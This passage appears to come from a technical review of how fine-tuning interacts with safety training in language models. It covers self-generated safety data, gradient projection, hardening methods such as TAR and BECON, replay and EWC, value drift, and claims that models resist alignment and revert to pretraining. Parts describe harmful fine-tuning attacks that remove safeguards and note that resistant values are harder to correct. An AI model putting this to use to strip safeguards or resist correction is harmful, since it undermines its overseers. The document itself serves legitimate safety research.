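Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes a model most when the training text contains tokens to which the model gave a low probability. If the model gives the correct next token a probability p, training pushes that token's score up in proportion to 1 − p, so a token at 90% gets a push of 0.1 and a token at 5% gets a push of 0.95. Text in another model's style contains many low-probability tokens, so training on it changes the parameters more, including ones that reasoning depends on.

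Lee and colleagues measured how well Qwen3-1.7B predicted different safety data before training. Its perplexity was 1.55 on answers it had generated itself and 7.35 on *STAR-1* (2025), a set of 1,000 safety examples with reasoning from a larger model. These figures correspond to typical token probabilities of about 65% and 14%. The push is one minus the probability, so it is roughly 0.35 for the model's own answers and 0.86 for *STAR-1*.

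Xie and colleagues reduced the mismatch by having the model rewrite existing safety examples in its own words. They replaced rewrites that were too long or commented on the task with the original text. The table gives average reasoning accuracy for s1.1-7B, which started at 57.8%.

| Safety data | Original text | Rewritten text |
|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% |
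| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% |

Models trained on the rewritten text gave safe answers at least 96% of the time, close to the rates with the original text. In a 32-billion-parameter model, the reasoning score fell from 68.4% to 47.0% after training on the original DirectRefusal data, but only to 60.1% after training on the rewritten version. Rewriting usually makes the fixed one-line reasoning in DirectRefusal more varied, and this variety may account for part of the benefit.

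Another experiment kept the number of examples at 600 and increased the rewritten share from 0% to 100%, which raised accuracy from 29.0% to 66.4%. However, accuracy with 600 unaltered examples was 16.4% in the earlier experiment, not 29.0%. Either the two experiments used different tests or the results vary considerably between runs.

The lightest training combined rewritten data with a form of LoRA. The share of safe answers rose to 98.7%, and the reasoning score rose slightly to 59.2%. Training on the original text with the same settings did not change safety. Familiar text may therefore help partly because the model can learn from it with much lighter training.

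### Safety data from the model itself

ThinkSafe, the method that Lee and colleagues propose, needs no existing answers. It has three steps:

1. Tell the model that a harmful request is harmful and that it should refuse, and record its reasoning and answer. For harmless requests, record its ordinary answer.
2. Discard any answer that a separate safety model judges unsafe.
3. Train the original model on the remaining answers, without the added instruction.

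Lee and colleagues give a mathematical reason to prefer the model's own answers. They use KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and show that:

divergence from the model = −ln(a) + divergence from the model's own accepted answers

Here a is the share of the model's ordinary answers that pass the safety check. The first term is 0.05 if 95% pass and 2.3 if 10% pass. No choice of safe training data can remove this term. The second term is zero only when the training data matches the model's own accepted answers. The instruction to refuse shifts those answers somewhat, so ThinkSafe reaches this minimum only for harmless requests. Lee and colleagues note that a small divergence does not guarantee good reasoning.

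The method did little harm to reasoning. Across seven models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, average reasoning scores changed by between −1.0 and +3.5 points. For Qwen3-4B, the share of harmful answers on one test fell from 38.2% to 9.6%, while the reasoning score rose from 74.5% to 77.2%.

Lee and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on answers from a DeepSeek model of similar size, and Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning score dropped by 22.6 points. The DeepSeek model was weaker, but Qwen3-1.7B ended up about 11 points below the DeepSeek model's average. Copying a weaker model therefore doesn't fully explain the drop, which supports the explanation based on unfamiliar text.

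The effect of safety training also depends on whether the examples include reasoning. *STAR-1* reports that removing the reasoning from its examples reduced the safety of reasoning models by 18.5%. An ordinary aligned model's safety, however, improved more without the reasoning (14.3%) than with it (10.7%).

### Reinforcement learning instead of imitation

In RL, the model trains on text it generated itself, so the training should disturb its existing skills less. *Beyond SFT* compares SFT and RL on the requests in STAR-1. A separate reward model scored the answers during RL. The reasoning columns average the four reported tests, and safety is the refusal rate, from 0 to 1, on a set of risky requests.

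| Training | DeepSeek-7B, reasoning | DeepSeek-7B, safety | Qwen3-8B, reasoning | Qwen3-8B, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 0.26 | 67.7% | 0.40 |
| SFT on SafeChain | 52.7% | 0.25 | 64.7% | 0.29 |
| SFT on R2D-R1 | 50.6% | 0.41 | 59.9% | 0.43 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 54.5% | 0.59 | 68.1% | 0.51 |
| RL on STAR-1 requests | 55.9% | 0.66 | 68.5% | 0.58 |

RL gave the best results, but it beat SFT on the same requests by only 1.4 and 0.4 points in reasoning. The choice of SFT data mattered much more, and STAR-1 caused no average loss.

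The researchers also measured entropy at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", where a model may change its line of reasoning. On AIME problems, SFT lowered this entropy from 3.12 to 2.73, while RL lowered it only to 3.00. They link the larger drop to weaker reasoning, but the model's AIME scores rose slightly after SFT.

RL is also slow. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, training Qwen3-0.6B took 21.3 hours with RL and about 3 hours with ThinkSafe, including the time to generate the data. ThinkSafe made the model safer than RL did, but the model's reasoning score was slightly lower (44.0% versus 45.7%). Adding a penalty for changing the model's answers to harmless requests raised ThinkSafe's reasoning score to 45.5%.

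### Removing the conflicting part of each step

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, keep the safety data and alter the training steps. At each step, ordinary training calculates a gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters the opposite way. A step that improves safety may raise the loss on general tasks. Their method, gradient projection, removes the part of the safety gradient that affects those tasks:

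projected gradient = g − (g · u₁)u₁ − (g · u₂)u₂ − …

g is the safety gradient. The vectors u₁, u₂ and so on have length 1, are at right angles to each other and span the gradients of a few general tasks.

For example, a model might have two parameters and one general task, whose gradient is (3, 4), so u = (0.6, 0.8). If the safety gradient is (1, −2), then g · u = 0.6 − 1.6 = −1, and the projected gradient is (1, −2) + (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, −1.2). With a learning rate of 0.1, the two methods have these approximate effects.

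| | Change in parameters | Change in safety loss | Change in general loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step | (−0.10, +0.20) | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| Projected step | (−0.16, +0.12) | −0.40 | 0 |

The projected step loses a fifth of the safety improvement and leaves the general task unharmed. This holds only for small steps and the chosen tasks. Gradients change during training, so Sun and colleagues recalculated those for the general tasks every 5 steps in DPO and every 30 in SFT. The method also removes any part of a safety step that would have improved the general tasks.

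They tested it on ordinary aligned models rather than reasoning models. These are the SFT results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Higher scores are better on every test, and the first two tests measure safety. SimpleQA consists of factual questions, and AdvGLUE tests how well a model handles deliberately altered text.

| Test | Before | Safety SFT | With general data mixed in | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
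| StrongREJECT | 44.8 | 90.5 | 70.4 | 87.4 |
| WildChat | 16.0 | 64.2 | 26.6 | 57.6 |
| IFEval | 64.3 | 57.3 | 53.4 | 63.0 |
| SimpleQA | 3.3 | 0.8 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| AdvGLUE | 77.6 | 69.5 | 75.4 | 69.7 |

Projection recovered most of the lost ability to follow instructions but slightly reduced safety, and it barely improved performance on AdvGLUE. It increased training time from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, while mixing in 10,000 general examples took over 4 hours.

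The summary figure, an average of percentage changes across ten tests, makes the method look better than these scores do. For SFT followed by DPO, projection raised the average from 34.0% to 42.7%, but about 7.5 points of that gain came from SimpleQA, where the score rose from 0.5 to 3.0.

### Ordering examples within the safety stage

Order can also matter within a single stage. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, arranged preference pairs from easy to hard, an approach similar in spirit to the one Sam and colleagues took in pretraining when they put general text before safety data. For each request, they compared the model's own answer with the safe and unsafe answers in the pair:

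margin = similarity to the safe answer − similarity to the unsafe answer

A high margin means the model already favours the safe answer, so the pair is easy. The researchers divided the pairs into three groups by difficulty and trained on the easiest group first. Within each group, the share of pairs available at step t of T was about √(t/T), so the easiest half was available after a quarter of the steps and the whole group by the end. DPO penalises a model for moving away from a reference model, and after each group the researchers replaced that reference with the newly trained model.

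The experiments used three models whose safeguards had been removed, and each version was trained with three random seeds. Compared with standard DPO, the full method lowered the average rate of harmful answers on unfamiliar requests from 23.5% to 9.9% and the success rate of five kinds of attack from 37.4% to 20.9%. Sorting the preference pairs from easy to hard, without the other changes, lowered the rate of harmful answers only to about 19%.

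The method also lowered MMLU scores relative to standard DPO, by 0.9 points for Qwen3-8B, 2.0 for LLaMA-3-8B and 3.0 for Yi-1.5-9B. These differences are larger than the variation between seeds. One possible cause is that each replacement of the reference model lets the trained model move further from where it started without a penalty. Kumar and colleagues did not train the models on a new skill afterwards, so the lower scores could reflect lost knowledge without any loss in the ability to learn.

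## Methods that make early safety training hard to undo

Ordinary safety training is easy to overwrite, which suggests that it does little to keep a model from learning new skills. But developers want their safety training to last, and a method that preserves a model's refusals might also stop the model from learning other things.

Researchers have tried two approaches. The first, called hardening, changes the safety training so that the model keeps its safeguards whatever training comes next. The second changes the later training instead, for example by mixing in old safety examples. This second approach works only if the developer controls the later training, as a company does when it fine-tunes its own model on a customer's data.

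### Trainability

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, set out four conditions for a hardened model. It should resist harmful training, remain as useful as before, resist harmful examples that its developers did not have, and still be able to learn harmless tasks. They call the last condition trainability. In words, it requires that:

best result of the hardened model after t₁ steps ≈ best result of the ordinary model after t₂ steps, with |t₁ − t₂| ≤ ε

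ε is the largest acceptable difference in the number of training steps. Suppose the ordinary model reaches 62% after 1,000 steps and ε is 100 (invented numbers). The hardened model must then reach about 62% within 1,100 steps. It can therefore fail the condition either by learning less or by learning too slowly.

Trainability compares only final results, but the usefulness condition requires the two models to start at about the same level. A model that meets both conditions therefore improves about as much as the model it is compared with. Rosati and colleagues recommend testing with tasks that models do badly before training, which leaves room to improve. They treat trainability as optional, since a model that can't learn anything new is still protected. But they warn that without it, people who only want to train a model for harmless purposes would have a strong reason to remove the protection.

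They also give an example of a method that fails the test. They trained Llama-2-7B-chat both to refuse harmful requests and to be worse at predicting harmful answers. The model then resisted a short run of harmful training and predicted ordinary text about as well as before, but it could no longer learn to turn sentences about video games into structured lists of facts. Checking only the model's general ability would not have revealed this.

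The example used just 300 harmful training examples, and Rosati and colleagues offer it only as an illustration. They did not train a version on the refusals alone, so we can't tell which part of the method caused the damage. The second part is the more likely cause, because models with ordinary refusal training can still learn a great deal, as the reasoning models in the *Safety Tax* experiments did.

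### Hardening a model in advance

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, developed a hardening method called TAR. It resembles meta-learning, in which researchers look for starting parameters that let a model learn new tasks quickly. TAR has the opposite aim for one kind of material, which the model should learn as slowly as possible. After giving the model an ordinary safeguard, the researchers repeat these steps:

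1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps on material that would undo the safeguard.
2. At several points during this training, measure how much of the safeguard the copy has lost.
3. Adjust the original model so that future copies will lose less, while keeping its handling of ordinary text close to what it was.
4. Discard the copy.

The first step is the inner loop, and the adjustments to the original model form the outer loop. The outer loop minimises:

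total loss = λ₁ × safeguard loss after the inner loop + λ₂ × loss on ordinary text

The second loss covers both the model's predictions and its internal activity. Tracing how each original parameter affects the result of 64 training steps would take too much computation, so Tamirisa and colleagues calculate the gradient for the fine-tuned copy and apply it directly to the original model.

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the trade-off between protection and general skill. As an invented example, suppose λ₂ is 1 and a change lowers the safeguard loss by 0.1 but raises the ordinary loss by 0.3. If λ₁ is 1, the total rises by 0.2, so training avoids the change. If λ₁ is 4, the total falls by 0.1, so training favours it.

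Tamirisa and colleagues found this trade-off in experiments with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, most of which used safeguards that suppress dangerous knowledge rather than teach values. For a biology safeguard, raising λ₁ from 1 to 4 made the knowledge harder to recover but lowered the model's MMLU score in other subjects from 62.5% to 54.7%. The original model had scored 67.3%. When they made the model's refusals harder to remove, its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

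Researchers trained two hardened models on economics texts to test whether they could still learn harmless material. The model with a biology safeguard improved from 59.7% to 64.7% on economics questions, and the one with a chemistry safeguard improved from 58.6% to 62.8%. Both safeguards held. Hardened models can therefore still learn, but without an unhardened model trained on the same texts, it's unclear whether hardening made them learn less.

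TAR can also narrow what a model can safely learn. Tamirisa and colleagues warn that if a user's training data includes some of the restricted material, the model may become worse at everything. This might happen to a user who trains a model on ordinary biology papers without any harmful intent.

Other hardening methods are less drastic:

- **Vaccine** finds small disturbances to the model's internal activity that would do the most damage, and trains the model to refuse despite them.
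- **Booster** simulates a step of harmful training and penalises the model according to how much it would learn from that step.
- **Representation noising** has three parts, according to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026). It weakens the model's predictions of harmful answers, preserves its skills on harmless tasks and pushes its internal activity on harmful text towards random noise.

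*Representation Noising* (2024) reports that Llama-2-7B-chat could still learn harmless tasks after this treatment. The tasks came from GEM, a collection of tests such as turning structured data into text.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, compared Vaccine and Booster with their own method, BECON. Like Booster, BECON reduces how much the model would learn from a step of harmful training. For a small step of length ρ, the improvement is approximately:

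fall in harmful loss ≈ ρ × size of the harmful gradient

BECON shrinks the gradient that harmful training follows, so the first steps of that training achieve little. It also gives the harmful loss much sharper curvature in some directions than in others, which tends to slow training further. Harmless training follows different gradients, so in principle it can proceed normally, though how well this works depends on how much the two kinds of gradient overlap. Several hardening methods have failed in later tests, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that BECON slows harmful training but does not prevent it.

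### Protecting safety during later training

Safety that fades during later training is a case of catastrophic forgetting, so researchers can borrow general methods for preventing forgetting. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) tested several of these methods. They first trained Llama-2-7B on 10,000 safety examples, half harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that sounded alarming. They then trained copies of this model on 5,000 GSM8K problems, 5,000 film-review sentences or 10,000 Python examples, with and without these methods.

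Replay mixes old safety examples into the new training. Alssum and colleagues kept a number of safety examples equal to 5% of the new data. One form of replay, called dark experience replay (DER), also stores the scores that the safety-trained model gave to each possible next token:

loss = loss on the new task + λ × (current scores − stored scores)²

Training can freely change how the model answers mathematics problems as long as its responses to the stored requests stay about the same. Another method, A-GEM, uses the stored examples for gradient projection, this time to keep training on the new task from weakening the model's safety.

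Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) needs no stored examples during the later training. It estimates how important each parameter is for safety and penalises changes to the important ones:

penalty = (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

θᵢ is the current value of a parameter, θᵢ* is its value after safety training, and Fᵢ is its estimated importance. Suppose λ is 2 and training moves two parameters by 0.2 each (again with invented numbers). If their importance is 5 and 0.1, the penalties are 0.2 and 0.004. The method restricts learning if the new skill depends on changing parameters that also matter for safety.

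Learning without forgetting (LwF) penalises differences between the model's final internal state on each new example and that of its safety-trained version. This could restrict learning more directly than replay does, because it discourages the model from changing how it represents a mathematics problem while learning to solve it. A method called Lisa alternates between training on the new task and on safety examples.

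In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) protect safety by choosing which new examples to train on. From each batch, they remove examples with unusually high or low loss and keep the 20% of the batch whose gradients are closest in size to the median.

Training examples with large gradients damaged safety the most. Many of them required a very short answer from a model that usually writes longer ones. This fits the finding that text in an unfamiliar style disrupts a model more.

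Bach and colleagues trained each of three aligned models on general instructions, then GSM8K, then medical questions, then reading comprehension. Their main score averages performance on the last three tasks, measured after each of the last three training stages, so it combines how well the models learn new tasks with how well they remember earlier ones.

*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces SafeHold, a method for models that write code. It uses only eight harmful requests and one standard refusal. At every training step, one penalty keeps the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply close to those of the original aligned model. A second penalty trains it to produce the whole refusal, because models often began to refuse and then gave a harmful answer.

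Tian and colleagues trained the models on 300 examples, all of them harmful, so their main experiment doesn't measure how well SafeHold lets a model learn a harmless task, though it does show what happens to existing programming skill.

### The measured cost

The table gives scores after training on the new task. For Vaccine, Booster and the first BECON row, the unprotected model had ordinary safety training. The second BECON row compares the hardened model with a base model. When a cell for Alssum and colleagues' tests has two scores, the first is for GSM8K and the second is for Python.

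| Method | Model | New task | Without protection | With protection | General test, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | Llama-3-8B | Economics texts | – | 64.7% | MMLU: 67.3%, 54.7% |
| Vaccine | Llama-2-7B | 1,000 GSM8K problems | 12.2% | 12.3% | – |
| Booster | Llama-2-7B | 1,000 GSM8K problems | 12.2% | 16.5% | – |
| BECON | Llama-2-7B | 1,000 GSM8K problems | 12.2% | 16.0% | – |
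| BECON and base model | Llama-2-7B | GSM8K | 18.2% | 16.0% | MMLU: 45.7%, 45.1% |
| Replay (DER) | Llama-2-7B | 5,000 GSM8K problems; 10,000 Python examples | 24.8%; 20.7% | 22.0%; 18.9% | – |
| Weight penalty (EWC) | Llama-2-7B | Same | 24.8%; 20.7% | 23.8%; 8.5% | – |
| LwF | Llama-2-7B | Same | 24.8%; 20.7% | 20.4%; 18.9% | – |
| Lisa | Llama-2-7B | 5,000 GSM8K problems | 24.8% | 19.6% | – |
| Sample selection | Qwen2.5-7B | Four datasets in turn | 59.1% | 60.9% | HellaSwag: 79.2%, 79.9% |
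| Sample selection | Llama-3.1-8B | Four datasets in turn | 46.5% | 46.4% | HellaSwag: 77.9%, 77.9% |
| Sample selection | Qwen3-4B | Four datasets in turn | 54.2% | 58.1% | HellaSwag: 71.0%, 70.1% |
| SafeHold | Five models | No harmless task | – | – | HumanEval: 38.2%, 48.4% |

The experiments by Alssum and colleagues give the clearest measure of learning. All the copies started from the same safety-trained checkpoint, so any difference between their final scores is a difference in how much they gained. On GSM8K, every protected copy gained less than the unprotected one, by between 1.0 and 5.2 points. The test had only 500 problems, so a difference of 1 point is five problems. But chance alone is unlikely to explain why every protected copy scored lower.

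Refusals probably don't explain the lower mathematics scores. In a related test with some harmful training data, the LwF model refused 3.0% of harmless but alarming-sounding requests after learning GSM8K, compared with 14.4% for the DER model. Yet LwF did slightly worse than DER on the mathematics problems. If refusals were lowering the scores, DER's score should have fallen more.

Lisa also lowered GSM8K accuracy in other experiments. Nguyen and colleagues found a drop from 12.2% to 10.0%. When Alssum and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on GSM8K with some harmful examples mixed in, Lisa lowered accuracy from 30.4% to 21.0%, whereas DER raised it to 32.6%. Both methods use stored safety examples, so safety data can't by itself explain why Lisa lowered accuracy.

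Sample selection helped Qwen3-4B mainly by helping it retain what it had learned from earlier tasks. After the GSM8K stage, the protected model averaged 58.2%, below the ordinary model's 60.7%. By the end of training, the protected model averaged 58.5% and the ordinary model 50.6%. Training on medical questions had sharply reduced the ordinary model's mathematics score, while the protected model kept most of its mathematical skill. A method that slightly slows learning can therefore leave a model more capable after several rounds of training.

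Training on fewer examples doesn't explain the gains from sample selection in the two Qwen models. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 58.9% when trained on randomly chosen examples, about 2 points lower than when trained on selected ones, and Qwen3-4B averaged 55.0%, about 3 points lower. Llama-3.1-8B did slightly better with randomly chosen examples, averaging 46.8%.

The SafeHold result is harder to interpret because average HumanEval scores rose from 42.0% for the original models to 48.4% after protected training, but fell to 38.2% after unprotected harmful training. The training data was general harmful text and contained no programming course that could explain the improvement. The improvement may have come from a change in how the models formatted their answers. The protected models also refused 2.7% of harmless but alarming-sounding requests, fewer than the original models did.

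### Does stronger protection mean weaker learning?

Stronger protection sometimes goes with weaker learning. In Alssum and colleagues' GSM8K experiment, EWC reduced accuracy the least but also gave the least protection, and the model still gave harmful answers to 44.8% of harmful requests. The other methods all kept this rate at 16% or below but reduced accuracy more. When Bach and colleagues chose examples with the smallest gradients rather than those near the median, the models became safer, but their average task scores were 0.8 to 1.9 points lower, which makes sense because a model can't learn much from examples that hardly change it.

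But the pattern doesn't hold across tasks or methods. On Python, the model trained with A-GEM gave harmful answers to only 0.4% of requests and matched the unprotected model's 20.7% accuracy. With EWC, it gave harmful answers to 8.7% of requests, and its accuracy was 12.2 points lower. In Bach and colleagues' experiments, however, EWC changed the average score by less than 1 point for all three models. A weight penalty such as EWC can evidently restrict learning very little or a lot, depending on the task and perhaps on how strongly the developer applies it.

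In some comparisons, the safest version was also the most capable. Booster and BECON made Llama-2-7B more resistant to harmful training and better at learning mathematics than ordinary safety training did. Tian and colleagues tested each part of SafeHold separately, and the full method gave the fewest harmful answers and the highest average HumanEval score. When Bach and colleagues kept a tenth of the examples instead of three fifths, Qwen3-4B became safer and its average task score rose from 57.2% to 59.3%.

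Methods that protect early safety training may improve both a model's safety and its other skills, partly because they prevent avoidable damage. Without protection, later training can make large, poorly directed changes to the model's parameters that harm both. Once a method prevents these changes, restricting training further is more likely to limit useful learning.

### Values or the means of fixing them

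Most of the clearly measured performance loss comes from protecting the safety training rather than from the training itself. Llama-3-8B-Instruct already refused harmful requests before Tamirisa and colleagues hardened it, so learning to refuse for the first time can't explain its lower MT-Bench score. In Alssum and colleagues' experiments, the protected and unprotected copies had the same safety training, so if that training had made the model worse at learning mathematics, it would have affected both. The protection caused the further loss of 1.0 to 5.2 points.

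The amount of safety data also made little difference to accuracy. When Alssum and colleagues increased the number of stored safety examples from 50 to 250, GSM8K accuracy went from 19.4% to 20.0% with Lisa and from 21.8% to 20.8% with DER. The training data in these tests again included some harmful examples. *GR-SAP* also found only a small drop in performance. Filtering dangerous biology out of the training data barely changed models' general scores, while TAR's biology safeguard lowered MMLU scores by 12.6 points.

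Ordinary safety training may itself reduce how much mathematics a model learns later. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, the base Llama-2-7B reached 18.2% on GSM8K after mathematics training, while the version with ordinary safety training reached 12.2%. These scores come from separate comparisons, but BECON's score was the same in both, so the mathematics training was probably the same too. If so, early safety training lowered the final score by 6 percentage points, and BECON recovered almost 4 of them.

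This is unusually direct evidence for a restriction, but it doesn't establish that the values caused it. The comparison doesn't include the models' scores before the mathematics training, so the safety-trained model may have started with a lower score. It had also had an extra round of SFT on a narrow kind of answer, while the base model had no comparable neutral training. Booster and BECON also aim to make models refuse harmful requests, but they led to much better mathematics scores, so refusal can't explain the whole loss.

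A better test would use the same methods to protect something unrelated to safety, such as British spelling. Experimenters could train one copy of a model to refuse harmful requests and another to use British spelling, then teach both mathematics with and without EWC. If EWC reduced mathematical learning equally in both copies, the reduction would come from the penalty itself. If EWC reduced it only in the copy trained to refuse, that would suggest that mathematics depends more on the parameters involved in refusal than on those involved in spelling. Comparing the two copies taught without EWC would also show whether training in refusal makes mathematics harder to learn than equally long training in spelling does.

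## Whether early values limit which values can be learned later

Learning a skill usually adds to what a model can do, while learning a value often means giving up another one. A model trained to be cautious might learn chemistry as quickly as any other model but still be hard to train to take risks. Early training could therefore limit which values a model can learn later without limiting which skills it can learn. Developers would want some of this resistance, since a model that takes on any value easily will also take on harmful ones. But if they had taught the wrong value, the same resistance would make it harder to correct.

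The two-copy experiment can test this if the copies start with different values and the later training teaches a value instead of a skill.

### Opinions learned in fine-tuning

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the opinions of four base models, Llama-3 3B and 8B and Qwen-3 4B and 8B, through post-training. The test had 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion, and each model answered every question five times. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. A model's value on a topic is the average of these probabilities across its answers. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of them.

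SFT changed these values quickly. Training the 3-billion-parameter Llama on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised its probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points. Most of that change came in the first 9% of training steps. Training the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 1 point and that of a supportive answer by 15. The models had picked up the stances in their training data. Among examples related to the test topics, 72.3% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive, although neither dataset was meant to teach opinions.

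Bhatia and colleagues then applied three kinds of preference optimisation. PPO is a common algorithm for RL with a separate reward model, and SimPO is a simpler variant of DPO that needs no reference model. The table shows the increase, in percentage points, in the probability of a supportive answer after training on UltraFeedback, a popular public set of answer pairs.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
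|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| Immigration | 11 | 2 | 18 |
| Climate change | 20 | 1 | 27 |

The researchers describe these changes as minimal. That is fair for some of them, but a 27-point change is not much smaller than the 38-point change from SFT.

The researchers suspected that the data caused the small changes. In most pairs, the preferred and rejected answers took a similar stance and differed in length, tone or style, so the model could learn little about values from them. To test this, they used another language model to write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They labeled the supportive answer as preferred in one version of the dataset and reversed the labels in the other.

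With this data, DPO raised the Llama model's support for immigration by 53 points, and SimPO raised it by 15. PPO barely changed it in either direction, probably because it penalises a model for moving away from its starting point. Weakening that penalty allowed larger changes. So the values seemed fixed largely because the later data gave the model little to learn about them, and partly because of the training method.

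One result does look like a restriction. After SFT, the model's responses rarely expressed opposition, and when the DPO labels favoured it, training moved the model only part of the way towards it. The researchers attribute this to DPO's reference model, which keeps the trained model close to the values it has already learned. But their SFT datasets produced mostly neutral or supportive models, so they couldn't check whether an initially opposed model would also move only part of the way towards support.

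### Preferences inherited from the starting model

Some values may begin in pretraining, which Bhatia and colleagues did not examine. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) looked for such values in reward models, which developers usually make by training an existing language model to score answers. They gave ten leading reward models prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and compared the scores of possible one-word answers. Models built on Meta's Llama tended to favour words about freedom and achievement, while those built on Google's Gemma tended to favour words about love and relationships. The pretrained Llama and Gemma models showed the same difference in their token probabilities.

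Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from small Llama and Gemma models, using identical preference data and settings. The gap between the Llama and Gemma reward models narrowed early in training and stopped changing about a third of the way through. Training on more data narrowed it further, and roughly 100,000 preference pairs largely removed it. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both after the same amount of data. Two published reward models, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, still differed clearly after more than 630,000 preference pairs. However, their developers had used a method designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities, which may also have preserved its preferences.

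This is close to the two-copy experiment, since the two models had different early preferences and were later trained on the same data. But Llama and Gemma also differ in design, vocabulary and the rest of their training. Ordinary preference pairs probably contain little about whether love matters more than freedom, so the later training signal may have been weak here too.

### The compression argument

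In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose that language models are elastic, meaning that they resist moving away from their pretraining and tend to return to it when later training disturbs them. This would be a general reason for early training to prevail over later training. Tice and colleagues cite this paper when they discuss models drifting back.

The argument treats a language model as a program for compressing text. If a model gives a token probability p, storing that token takes about −log₂ p bits, so a token at 50% takes 1 bit and a token at 1% takes about 6.6. Training a model to predict text better therefore trains it to compress that text better. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly. When it compresses several datasets together, the largest has the most influence on its probabilities.

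Suppose a model has learned a large pretraining dataset and a small alignment dataset, and a developer adds a very small amount of different data. Ji and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that the new data disturbs the model's fit to the alignment data far more than its fit to the pretraining data. They compare the datasets to springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches a weak spring further than a stiff one:

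F ∝ |Dᵢ| × Δᵢ

|Dᵢ| is the size of dataset i, and Δᵢ is the change in how far the model's probabilities are from that dataset, measured by KL divergence. F is the same for every dataset, so the change is inversely proportional to size. If the pretraining dataset is 1,000 times as large as the alignment dataset, the fit to the alignment data changes about 1,000 times as much, up to a constant factor.

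By this argument, values would last longest if developers included a lot of value data in pretraining. The 5.5 billion tokens that Tice and colleagues spread through training are more than many SFT stages use. Their results only partly fit the argument, because a model trained on an equally large set of documents about badly behaved AI was less misaligned than the baseline after post-training.

Another important limitation of the proof is that it describes a model fitted to all the datasets together. Developers train on them one after another, which gives the most recent data an advantage beyond what its size would give it. Ji and colleagues consider the main theoretical weakness to be their assumption that the probabilities of different responses follow a particular distribution, with a few very common responses and many rare ones.

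### Testing for elasticity

Their first experiment tested whether moving a model away from its pretraining is harder than moving it back. They fine-tuned three Llama base models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, on each of three datasets and saved three checkpoints during each run. Then they collected each checkpoint's answers to new prompts and trained the other checkpoints from that run on them. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons. On the safety dataset, the differences ranged from 0.0007 to 0.043, and most losses were between 0.2 and 0.3.

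The direction is consistent, but elasticity is only one possible cause. The later checkpoint had already passed through the earlier one's state, so it may have been relearning earlier behavior. The earlier checkpoint's answers may also have been easier to predict.

Ji and colleagues' second experiment tested how quickly models lose good behaviour. They trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. They did the same with positive and negative film reviews. Models trained on more safe answers or positive reviews started with better scores, but their scores fell faster at first, then levelled off. The early drop was also faster in larger Qwen models (they tested 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in TinyLlama checkpoints with more pretraining (from 2 to 3 trillion tokens).

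Some of these results have simpler explanations. A model that starts with a higher score can drop by more, and unsafe examples teach unsafe behaviour directly, regardless of pretraining's influence. The TinyLlama result may also reflect the fragility that Springer and colleagues found after long pretraining, since a fragile model loses recently learned behaviour more easily.

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) repeated the experiment in both directions with base models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Safe models quickly became unsafe when trained on unsafe answers, and models trained to give harmful advice quickly lost that tendency when trained on good advice.

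They also derive an equation that splits the change in a model's behaviour into a push from the new data and a rebound from the model's own probabilities. In its simplest form, where training on one token doesn't affect any other, the rebound is:

rebound = −p × Σaᵢ² + (1 − p) × Σbⱼ²

Here p is the probability of an aligned answer, aᵢ is the share of aligned answers that take form i, and bⱼ is the share of unaligned answers that take form j. A negative rebound pushes the model away from alignment. Suppose p is 0.9, the aligned answers are all refusals, and the unaligned answers are spread evenly over 100 forms. If every refusal uses the same sentence, the rebound is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about −0.90. If the refusals are spread evenly over ten sentences, it is about −0.09. Values taught through repetitive examples should therefore be easier to undo.

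The results were consistent with this. Models trained on a single fixed refusal lost their safety faster than models trained on varied refusals, even when the comparison began at the same level of safety. The same happened when the later data was Alpaca, which is unrelated to safety. However, all the models had been briefly trained on Alpaca at the start, so this result may partly reflect a return to familiar data.

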